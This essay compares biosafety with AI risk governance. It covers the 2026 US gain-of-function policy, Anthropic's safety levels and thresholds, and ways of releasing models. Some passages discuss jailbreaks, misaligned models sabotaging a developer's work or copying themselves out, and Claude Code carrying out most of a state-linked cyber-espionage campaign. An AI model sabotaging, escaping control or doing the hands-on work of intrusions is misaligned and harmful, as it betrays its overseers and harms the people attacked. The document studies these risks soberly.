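The new American policy comes close to a two-category scheme, so it provides a practical test. It stems from Executive Order 14292, which President Trump issued in May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 DURC policy. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

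The White House issued the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), in response to fears about "gain-of-function" research. The term covers experiments that enable an organism to do more than it could before. Kelle and Dando (2026), in *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*, point out that much of this work is useful and only a small part of it raises biosecurity concerns.

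The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers research that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes with a biological agent. These outcomes are nearly the same as the seven in the 2014 DURC policy.

Work that might meet the definition goes to a committee at the researcher's institution and then to a single government-wide review body. The researcher must change the experiment so that it stays outside the ban. Under the DURC rules, by contrast, the sensitive work itself could continue under a risk mitigation plan. An institution that breaks the new rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

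Knowledge comes into the policy in four places:

- **Definition of biosecurity.** Biosecurity includes protecting "critical relevant biological materials and information" against theft, misuse and other threats.
- **Possible harms.** The significant negative consequences of research "could include an information hazard". The policy does not define that term.
- **Safeguards.** A risk mitigation plan can include cybersecurity, controls on technology transfer, notice to journals before submission, and other management of information sharing.
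- **Computational work.** Research done purely on computers is not prohibited, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person that the government has listed.

### What changed when the DURC label went

For some experiments, the new policy gives more weight to knowledge than the old one did. One example would be a federally funded laboratory repeating the mousepox experiment. Mousepox virus was not on the 2014 list of agents, but the new policy has no such list and covers agents that cause disease in animals. Defeating a vaccine is still one of the seven outcomes.

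The laboratory would still have to consider whether the work could have serious consequences for society. The altered virus is no threat to people, so the main danger is that someone might use the same method on smallpox. The laboratory can count that danger under the clause about information hazards. On this reading, the policy covers the experiment that started the debate, though an official could read the clause more narrowly.

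DURC review depended on whether someone could misapply the results of research. The new definition covers only work with a biological agent, and it counts an information hazard only as a possible consequence of that work. A computer model that designs a new toxin therefore falls outside the ban until someone proposes to make the toxin. The 2026 policy replaces the 2024 policy's voluntary guidance on such models with a plan for a group of federal agencies to monitor developments in biology and artificial intelligence.

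Purely computational work is the clearest case of knowledge misuse, because it involves no microbe that could escape or be stolen. The ban does not cover such work unless entities of concern take part in the research, regardless of what the model can do.

The rules on publication are looser too. A DURC plan had to cover how researchers would share their results throughout the project. The new policy mentions information sharing only as one possible safeguard and suggests journals consider setting up their own reviews. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, lists "safeguarding knowledge related to high-risk experiments" among the policy's benefits, but adds that the government does not intend to impede publication.

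The two aims are compatible if the government protects knowledge mainly by not funding the experiments that would produce it. An experiment that never happens cannot cause an accident, produce material that could be stolen or yield findings that could be misused. This may be why a single broad definition of biosecurity causes few problems in a policy built around a ban. The distinction matters more for research that goes ahead, because someone still has to decide which materials to lock up and which findings to publish.

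The government still uses separate rules for accidents and theft. The select agent regulations remain in force, and in August NIH (2026) proposed a biosafety policy that would replace its guidelines on recombinant DNA and cover all biohazards. The DURC label is also still used outside government. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a *Nature* article by Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey, who want DURC policies to reflect the risks of artificial intelligence.

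### Critics and defenders

Defenders of the policy argue that the old system rarely stopped anything. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) complained that the panel set up in 2017 had allowed almost all of the few experiments it reviewed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* quotes NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, who wrote that some categories of research are too risky to pursue. He added that everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and that the government will hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable.

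The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the definitions are broad while the penalties are high. It says the line between "dangerous" and "potential dangerous" gain-of-function research is ambiguous, and it expects the bans to weaken preparations for outbreaks. Allen Segal, its strategy chief, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

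In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) interviewed two experts who also had doubts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said that in practice the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. The vagueness he describes also makes the mousepox example uncertain, because much depends on how reviewers interpret the undefined term "information hazard".

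These objections are mostly about which experiments will stop and have little to do with the knowledge that comes from permitted work. Kelle and Dando, writing before the policy appeared, offer a possible explanation. They argue that American oversight of this research relied on self-governance by scientists until the controversy over the origins of COVID-19 brought in the president and Congress, who preferred legally enforced limits. Because much of that controversy was about a suspected laboratory accident, a policy that grew out of it would naturally start with dangerous microbes and treat information as a side issue.

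The review body was due by 18 October 2026. Guidance from the funding agencies was due by 17 November, although another passage of the policy allows them until January 2027. Projects that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous remain suspended until both exist, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It is unclear whether the government met either deadline. The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy on the day the guidance was due and mentioned neither the guidance nor a functioning review body, but this omission is weak evidence either way.

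### Intent, the thing controlled, or the control that works

The line between misuse of knowledge and biosecurity could plausibly depend on the actor's intent, on whether the thing to be controlled is material or information, or on which control works. The table applies these three criteria to six cases.

| Case | Is anyone hostile? | Material or information? | What could the original holder do? |
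|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher breathes in a virus at the bench | No | Material | Improve containment |
| An employee steals a vial | Yes | Material | Lock the freezer and check staff |
| A hacker copies an unpublished sequence | Yes | Information | Secure the computers |
| A terrorist follows a published method | Yes | Information | Avoid the experiment or publish less |
| A careless laboratory repeats a published experiment | No | Information, then material | Avoid the experiment or publish less |
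| A company sells dangerous DNA to a customer | Perhaps | Material | Screen orders and customers |

Classifying by intent separates the terrorist from the careless laboratory, even though whoever wrote the original paper would have to take the same precautions against both. It also groups the terrorist with the employee and the hacker, although the holder could have kept those two out.

Sorting by the thing controlled works somewhat better, since most published dangers are information. But it groups the hacker with the terrorist, although a password can stop only the hacker. It also groups the DNA company with the owner of the stolen vial, although a better warehouse lock would not help when the company hands over its product willingly. Nextgov reports that technology executives and scientists signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping for synthetic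 DNA orders.

The best of the three tests is to ask which control would prevent the harm. If the holder can prevent it by keeping out people without permission, the problem belongs to biosecurity. If the harm comes from something the holder supplies on purpose, the holder has to decide what to produce, what to release and who should receive it. By this test, knowledge misuse is separate from biosecurity, but it belongs to a slightly wider group of problems that includes the sale of DNA. Intent is still useful within each category for judging how likely an attack is.

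Under this test, the same information can change category. Before publication, a laboratory can protect a dangerous method with passwords and staff checks, but those measures no longer protect it once the paper is out. Applying the test to a new technology is also harder than asking about intent, because someone must first find out which controls work.

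## What did AI safety levels take from biosafety, and which risks do they combine?

Anthropic introduced its AI safety levels in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments that took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) modelled the levels "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels. It promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it lacked the safeguards for a model's level. The policy concerns catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as those that kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

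Biosafety levels mainly address accidents, but the two standards that make up Anthropic's third level, ASL-3, mainly address hostile people. One covers users who try to get dangerous help from a model, and the other covers thieves who try to copy it. Anthropic's policy covers accidents elsewhere, in its requirements for models that can do AI research or sabotage the company's work.

### How the levels work

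Like a biosafety level, an AI safety level (ASL) is a set of precautions that adds to those of the level below. The first version of the policy described four levels:

- **ASL-1** was for models that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. They needed no special safeguards.
- **ASL-2** was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Such a model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine could not find, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic put its own model at the time, Claude 2, at this level.
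- **ASL-3** was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed a limited ability to act on their own.
- **ASL-4** had no firm definition. Anthropic promised to write one before it trained an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic described each level as an if-then rule: if a model has certain dangerous capabilities, certain safeguards must be in place. The company would test for the next level's capabilities every three months, and also during training each time "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as computing power. The tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model set off the warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were, or until it had shown that the test was too cautious.

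Defining AI safety levels is harder than writing biosafety rules because biologists can study Ebola virus before they decide how to contain it, while Anthropic had to plan for models that nobody had built yet. The biosafety scale also stops at four, but Anthropic expected to need levels above ASL-4. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objected that standards without an upper limit could keep changing and let companies postpone safety measures. An open-ended scale may also suggest that safeguards can always keep up with capabilities, though nobody knows whether they can.

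Anthropic at first used one term for two things that biologists keep separate, the danger (the risk group) and the precautions (the biosafety level). Officially, ASL-3 was a set of safeguards, but the company also called a model that needed them an "ASL-3 model". This label covered two kinds of risk. A model that knew a great deal about pathogens but worked poorly on its own would be mainly a misuse risk, while one that worked well on its own but knew little about pathogens would be mainly an accident risk.

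Anthropic separated capabilities from safeguards in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. From then on, a "capability threshold" described what a model could do, and an ASL standard described a set of safeguards. Each threshold could require its own combination of standards.

### The two ASL-3 standards

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect in May 2025, the month the company first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. The threshold for the full set of these safeguards was CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. The baseline was what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

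The **Deployment Standard** covered misuse by users, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had to show that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts to bypass them. It needed several layers of protection, such as refusal training and classifiers, so that one layer could catch what another missed. Experts acting as attackers had to test the whole system. Anthropic also had to find and fix "jailbreaks" (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards) before they gave an attacker much help. Vetted users could get a less restricted version if other controls gave the same assurance.

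The **Security Standard** dealt with theft of the model weights. It had more in common with the select agent rules than with biosafety levels, because it relied on access controls, monitoring, traps for intruders and audits. Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. The standard covered theft by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, but not by governments that specifically targeted Anthropic or by about ten other groups with similar resources.

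The Security Standard also did not cover employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights. The select agent rules, by contrast, require the closest checks on people with access to the most dangerous agents. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make this possible. It added that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is fair if a thief keeps the model private, but a single employee could also publish the weights, and then anyone could run the model without safeguards.

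If Anthropic could not meet the Deployment Standard, even with temporary measures, it would replace the model with a weaker one. If it could not meet the Security Standard, it would delete the model's weights, because they could be stolen even if no one was using the model.

The risk of theft also affected how Anthropic tested its models. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic expected that a thief could remove a stolen model's refusals for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the original training, so it tested for dangerous knowledge on versions of the model without the usual refusals. It considered refusals only when judging whether the finished product was safe to offer to users.

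### Where accidents come in

The 2023 policy used "containment" more broadly than biologists do. Its "containment risks" were the risks of merely possessing a powerful model, including theft and the model escaping on its own while the company used it internally.

The ASL-3 containment measures dealt almost entirely with theft. Anthropic thought a model at that level probably couldn't get past even simple security measures or survive for long outside. But it planned to monitor internal use of the model, partly for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions".

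The 2023 policy also included a test of whether a model could act on its own. Its five sample tasks would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to retrain another language model so that it insulted anyone who asked about its birthday but otherwise behaved normally. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it reached ASL-3 if it passed half the tasks. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this level of ability did not need ASL-3 safeguards. Passing would instead lead to further testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards.

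The accident side then moved to two new thresholds for AI research and development. By version 2.2, the thresholds and safeguards fitted together like this:

| Capability threshold | Deployment Standard | Security Standard | Argument that misaligned models are under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3: helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons and use them | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | Not required |
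| CBRN-4: substantially helps a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected | Not required |
| AI R&D-4: can do all the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher | No upgrade required | ASL-3 | Required |
| AI R&D-5: dramatically speeds up AI progress | No upgrade specified | At least ASL-4 | Expected |

A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing risks from such models and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. It could use evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour, and about measures such as monitoring.

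The change log for version 2.2 explains that Anthropic worried about AI R&D-4 because AI systems might sabotage the company's work from the inside. This danger generally did not depend on theft of the weights, yet AI R&D-4 required the Security Standard, whose main purpose was to stop theft. Good security might also prevent a model from copying itself out of the company, but the written argument mattered more for a model that wrote subtly faulty code in its normal work, because security would do much less to prevent that.

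By 2025, Anthropic's numbered standards covered misuse and theft but not accidents. The 2025 policy recognised this gap and gave an AI system that tries to subvert its operators' goals as an example of a future risk that might change the framework.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). The company had concluded that the model did not reach the AI R&D-4 threshold, but found it increasingly difficult to be confident of this, so it wrote the report without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. This was cautious, and it also showed how hard the threshold was to apply.

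### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

When Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, it reported that the ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible but the thresholds had been much more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). For example, tests of biological knowledge could no longer show that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high either. Some of the safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A RAND report on protecting model weights, for instance, described its highest security standard, SL5, as currently not possible.

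The biosafety scale did not have this problem, because people had already built laboratories that met BSL-4 requirements. Anthropic never finished defining ASL-4, and it now uses ASLs only to describe its present safeguards. For more capable models, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what a developer should be able to argue about safety and which people or systems the argument must cover, rather than a fixed list of controls, which Anthropic considers too rigid.

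Version 3.0 also split the threshold for weapons. The two new thresholds go by the short names CB-1 and CB-2, though the policy itself does not use these labels:

- **CB-1, non-novel weapons.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and to deploy them.
- **CB-2, novel weapons.** The model can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds.

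CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3, without radiological and nuclear weapons. CB-2 differs more from the old CBRN-4, which was about help for state programmes. Anthropic revised CB-2's definition in version 3.3 (May 2026) to better match the threat it had in mind.

The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds both concern misuse. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections at CB-1, and to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses at CB-2. It recommends stronger protections for the industry as a whole. At CB-2, these should make even well-funded attackers unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights.

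Accidents now have their own threshold, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. A model reaches this threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that such sabotage will not happen. At first, they might show that the model isn't capable of it. Later, they would probably also need to restrict what the model can reach, review its code, monitor it, and have evidence that it does not tend to deceive people.

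Anthropic's promises on sabotage are less specific than those on weapons. For CB-1, its policy says it will keep classifiers, vetting of trusted users and other measures in place. For sabotage, it promises to describe its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk in regular public Risk Reports. It expects to meet the industry standard but does not guarantee that it will.

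The last threshold, for automated research, combines all the risks. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue separately that users and thieves will not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe, that employees with full access will not either, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. The policy no longer has numbered tiers for these risks.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund were most worried that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. They thought the company was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But the old commitment had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent protections.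 Williams and Freund eventually took a more favourable view, because they preferred honesty about these limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, although these still rely largely on the company's own account.

One argument for the change was that the old system gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy reduces that incentive but also commits Anthropic to less. Anthropic still commits to delaying highly capable models in some circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

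Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and did not change the weapons thresholds. Its main change was to the threshold for automated research. A model does not cross this threshold if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant.

### "Biosafety thresholds" that concern misuse

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares the thresholds at which members' policies call for further testing or stronger safeguards. In the most common version, a model crosses the threshold when it can significantly help people with limited scientific training obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them. Despite the word "biosafety" in the title, these thresholds don't concern laboratory accidents.

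A biologist would call that a dual-use or biosecurity problem. People may be using "biosafety" to mean AI safety applied to biology, since "AI safety" often covers deliberate misuse as well as accidents. As a result, a company that looks for "biosafety experts" to test a model may find people who know how to prevent laboratory infections, when it also needs people who know how someone would plan an attack.

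The thresholds are difficult to apply. The companies agree that the help must be "significant" or "meaningful", but according to the Frontier Model Forum they have no shared definition of either word. They also use different baselines. Anthropic compared its models with the resources of 2023, OpenAI used those of 2021, and Amazon used whatever was publicly available at the time. A fixed year prevents a company from making a new model look harmless by comparing it with other recent models. However, it becomes less realistic over time, because attackers will use whatever exists now.

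An attacker also needs materials and a laboratory, so the forum treats reaching the threshold as a reason for more assessment or stronger safeguards, not as proof that an attack is likely.

### Is biology a useful comparison?

The analogy with biology in general warrants caution. A pathogen attacks human bodies, which change little and which doctors have long studied. An AI system could also do harm through computers, power grids, financial systems or politics, and nobody understands all of these equally well. Precautions that work against one type of harm may be useless against another.

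Defences against biological risks are also much older and better tested than those against AI risks. Countries have vaccines, disease surveillance and public health agencies, and a treaty bans biological weapons. Scientists also have a personal reason to follow biosafety rules, because a careless scientist may be the first to fall ill, whereas an AI developer who skips a safeguard faces no such immediate danger.

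Anthropic borrowed biosafety's method of assessing a hazard and matching precautions to it, but few of its controls. The method makes sense for many technologies, including ones that otherwise have little in common with microbiology. Biosafety guidance also recommends stricter precautions when little is known about an organism. Anthropic follows a similar rule when it applies ASL-3 safeguards to models that it cannot confidently place below a threshold.

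The objection about the many ways AI could do harm is weaker for CB-1 and CB-2 than for AI in general. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the pathogen still attacks human bodies, so vaccines and disease surveillance can still limit the damage. Computer security is a better guide than biology for theft of weights. Biosafety offers little beyond the general idea of containment for sabotage by a misaligned model, because a virus does not try to hide its behavior from the people who study it.

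Some of the differences have also narrowed. California, New York and the European Union have adopted laws or codes under which leading AI developers must publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The difference in incentives is harder to dismiss. A laboratory that works carefully protects its own staff, but an AI company that pauses to improve its safeguards may fall behind competitors that don't. Anthropic gave this risk as a reason for dropping its unconditional commitments.

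## Is a deployed AI model more like a dangerous material, a publication or an expert consultant?

The best comparison depends on how people get access to the model. Weights stored on a company's servers are most like a dangerous material, because someone could steal them. A model that users reach over the internet is more like an expert consultant, because it answers each user's questions and the company can turn a user away. A model whose weights anyone can download is closest to a publication, although unlike a publication it can answer questions. None of these comparisons fits well when a model does the work itself instead of giving advice.

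### What each comparison implies

If a model is treated as a dangerous material, its holder records where every copy is, limits who can reach it and controls any transfer, as laboratories do with select agents. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023), which adapts the NSABB's categories of dual-use research to AI, points out a weakness in this comparison: an AI system, unlike a toxin, is not harmful by nature. A file of weights does nothing until someone runs it, and the same model may then help one person design a vaccine and another plan a fraud. Developers also have to test what each new model can do, whereas a laboratory can look up an organism on a list.

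Treating a model as a publication means reviewing it before release, because nobody can do much afterwards. The NSABB reviewed the H5N1 papers for this reason. Grinbaum and Adomaitis favour a similar approach for AI and would classify research on powerful generative models as DURC.

A consultant has duties toward each client throughout the work. A chemist who advises companies can ask who a new client is and what the advice is for, decline the job, or leave halfway through if the client's questions become alarming. The law sometimes requires such care, since export controls can cover technical assistance as well as goods. Nobody can sue an AI model or take away its licence, so the duties have to fall on the company that provides it.

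### Comparing the three on the same features

| | Dangerous material | Publication | Expert consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be copied? | Yes, if it is a living organism and the holder has the skill to grow it | Yes, by anyone | No, and training another expert takes years |
| Can it be recalled? | Sometimes | No | The consultant can stop advising but cannot take back past advice |
| Does it answer follow-up questions? | No | No | Yes |
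| Can the provider see and refuse the user? | Yes, except a thief | Rarely | Yes |
| Does it adapt to the user's mistakes? | No | No | Yes |

Laboratory work often goes wrong, so follow-up questions and adaptation are important. Suppose a student's cell cultures keep dying. A paper describes how an experiment was done, but the student cannot learn from it which of their own steps failed. A consultant can ask about the temperature and the growth medium, suggest a change, and suggest another if that does not work. A language model can do the same at any hour for any number of people, although only experiments can show how much this would help someone with harmful aims.

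The same questions have different answers for the three main ways of holding or releasing a model:

| | Weights on a company's servers | Model reached through an interface | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be copied? | Yes, exactly, by anyone who gets in | Not directly, but users can train an imitation on its answers | Yes, by anyone |
| Can it be recalled? | Not after a theft | The company can end access but cannot take back past answers | No |
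| Does it answer follow-up questions? | Only when someone runs it | Yes | Yes |
| Can the provider see and refuse the user? | Yes, except a thief | Yes | No |
| Does it adapt to the user's mistakes? | Only when someone runs it | Yes | Yes |
| Closest comparison | Material | Consultant | Publication that also gives advice |

The model weights stored on servers closely resemble a dangerous material, and keeping them secure is the right response. Copying them is easier than growing a virus because it takes no biological skill, but a thief needs powerful computers to run a large model.

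A company that provides its model through an interface is something like a consultant's employer, but it usually knows its users less well than a consultant knows clients. It may have little more than an email address and payment card details for each user, so it may not recognise someone it has refused if they return under another name.

A company can also give clients different levels of access to a model, much as a consultant might discuss a dangerous procedure with a hospital but not with a stranger. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available only to customers of one Anthropic security product and to organisations that pass a verification programme.

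An open-weight model resembles both a publication and a consultant. People can copy it as freely as a paper, and its developer cannot recall it, but it also gives advice. A reader who gets stuck on a published method may have nobody to ask, and a consultant who helps can become suspicious and stop. Someone who runs a downloaded model gets similar help without that supervision.

Honest users benefit from the same combination. As an example of what people can do with a model they own, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

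### How a model changes category

A single model can resemble both a dangerous material and an expert consultant. A company that offers a model through an interface must guard the model's weights and screen its users, which is why Anthropic's ASL-3 has one standard for security and another for deployment.

A model can also move from one category to another without any change in what it can do. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights. According to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. After the leak, the company could no longer decide who used the model.

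A company can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time, but it cannot recall the copies afterwards. This is a reason to apply the publication test, review before release, to any decision that would let the weights out, even if the company has safely offered the same model through an interface for months.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-known early attempt to review a language model before release was OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

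OpenAI then released four versions of the model, from smallest to largest, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The version with 124 million parameters (weights) came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. At each stage, the company used what it had learned from the smaller models to decide about the larger ones.

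Meanwhile, four research organisations studied the model under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. For example, Cornell University looked at how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use the model.

OpenAI also monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought media coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion. If so, the announcement was an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because it drew the attention of people with bad intentions to a technology they might have overlooked.

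The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence that the staged release of GPT-2 prevented harm. The model was much less capable than later ones, so there may have been little harm to prevent. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals.

The strategy could work only until someone else built a similar model. Students at the Technical University of Munich and Brown University independently replicated GPT-2 during 2019. One decided not to publish, but another group published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results whatever OpenAI did. The nine months gave researchers time to study detection and misuse.

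### Structured access

OpenAI offered the next model, GPT-3, through an interface in 2020 and did not release the weights. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, used this as an early example of letting people use a model without giving them a copy. He compared the approach to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. He did not count GPT-2 as an example because OpenAI had only chosen which versions to release, and anyone who had a version could alter it.

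Shevlane starts by observing that a model is both information and a tool. Partial disclosure works well for facts, such as medical records. It works badly for know-how, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for good or harm.

Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get nothing from the model without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the full model, including its offensive replies. The proposal to publish the H5N1 papers without their methods had a similar weakness.

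An interface avoids this choice because the provider can control each use. With GPT-3, OpenAI prohibited spam, allowed low-risk uses such as extracting keywords, and judged other uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could monitor what users did, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules as it learned more. Shevlane compared this to a laboratory that makes DNA to order and screens each request.

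The provider also has to stop users from getting round these controls by making their own version of the model. Keeping the weights private prevents direct copying, and limiting the number of questions makes it harder to train an imitation on the answers. Shevlane considered whether similar limits could work in models that people download. Researchers have, for example, tried encrypting the weights and designing networks that perform badly if anyone retrains them. He thought controlling software on someone else's computer would remain difficult.

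Structured access lets a company decide who may use a powerful technology, and the company has a commercial interest in the decision. Shevlane replied that open release lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access instead. That is a fair reply only if they do. OpenAI wrote the rules for GPT-3 itself, whereas *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run the tiers of access.

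Review before release is still useful for discoveries a company makes with its own models. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published papers on a method that unreleased Claude models found for solving some of the mathematical problems behind two new encryption standards. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*, the company also shared the findings with outside cryptographers and the US government. In its tests, the company found no practical threat to widely used security systems.

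After weeks of speculation that the result might break online security, Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne said there had been little reason to keep it secret for so long. Anthropic had to weigh openness against caution much as the H5N1 researchers did, and its decision was about sharing a finding, not about giving access to the model that produced it.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

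The protection an interface gives depends partly on how soon people can download an equally capable model. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch AI's index of overall capability was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated a similar lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models could complete.

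The more recent *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the leading open-weight model on 3 December, when the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

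These are gaps in general ability, and the gap for dangerous knowledge could be smaller or larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed on Raschka's index, but PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. An open model might also be unusually good at biology, or unusually bad at it if its developer removed the relevant material from the training data. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a given score with private models before they release anything, so open models may be further behind the first model to reach that score than his figures show.

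If the gap for dangerous abilities is similar, restricting a closed model delays determined people by a few months. The value of the delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. Software companies can fix many flaws in four months, but that is a short time to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. The restriction works for longer against people who would never go to the trouble of running their own model.

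Governments have so far left most of these decisions to developers. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises work by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, who had recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models and proposed staged release or gated access instead.

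Epoch AI separates open-weight models that anyone may use without restriction, such as Kimi K2.6, from those whose licences limit their use, such as Google's Gemma 4. A licence can make a use unlawful, but it doesn't enable the developer to see or stop that use.

Mozilla also examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without it, outsiders can run and alter a model but would struggle to rebuild it from scratch. This limits researchers, but it matters much less for misuse, because someone who wants to remove a model's refusals needs only the weights.

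### When models do the work

In all three comparisons, a person has to commit the harmful act. A thief has to grow a stolen virus, a reader has to carry out a published method, and a client has to act on a consultant's advice. AI agents, which use a model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools, can do much of this work instead.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an espionage campaign that the company detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes was working for the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

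Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In a shorter account, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

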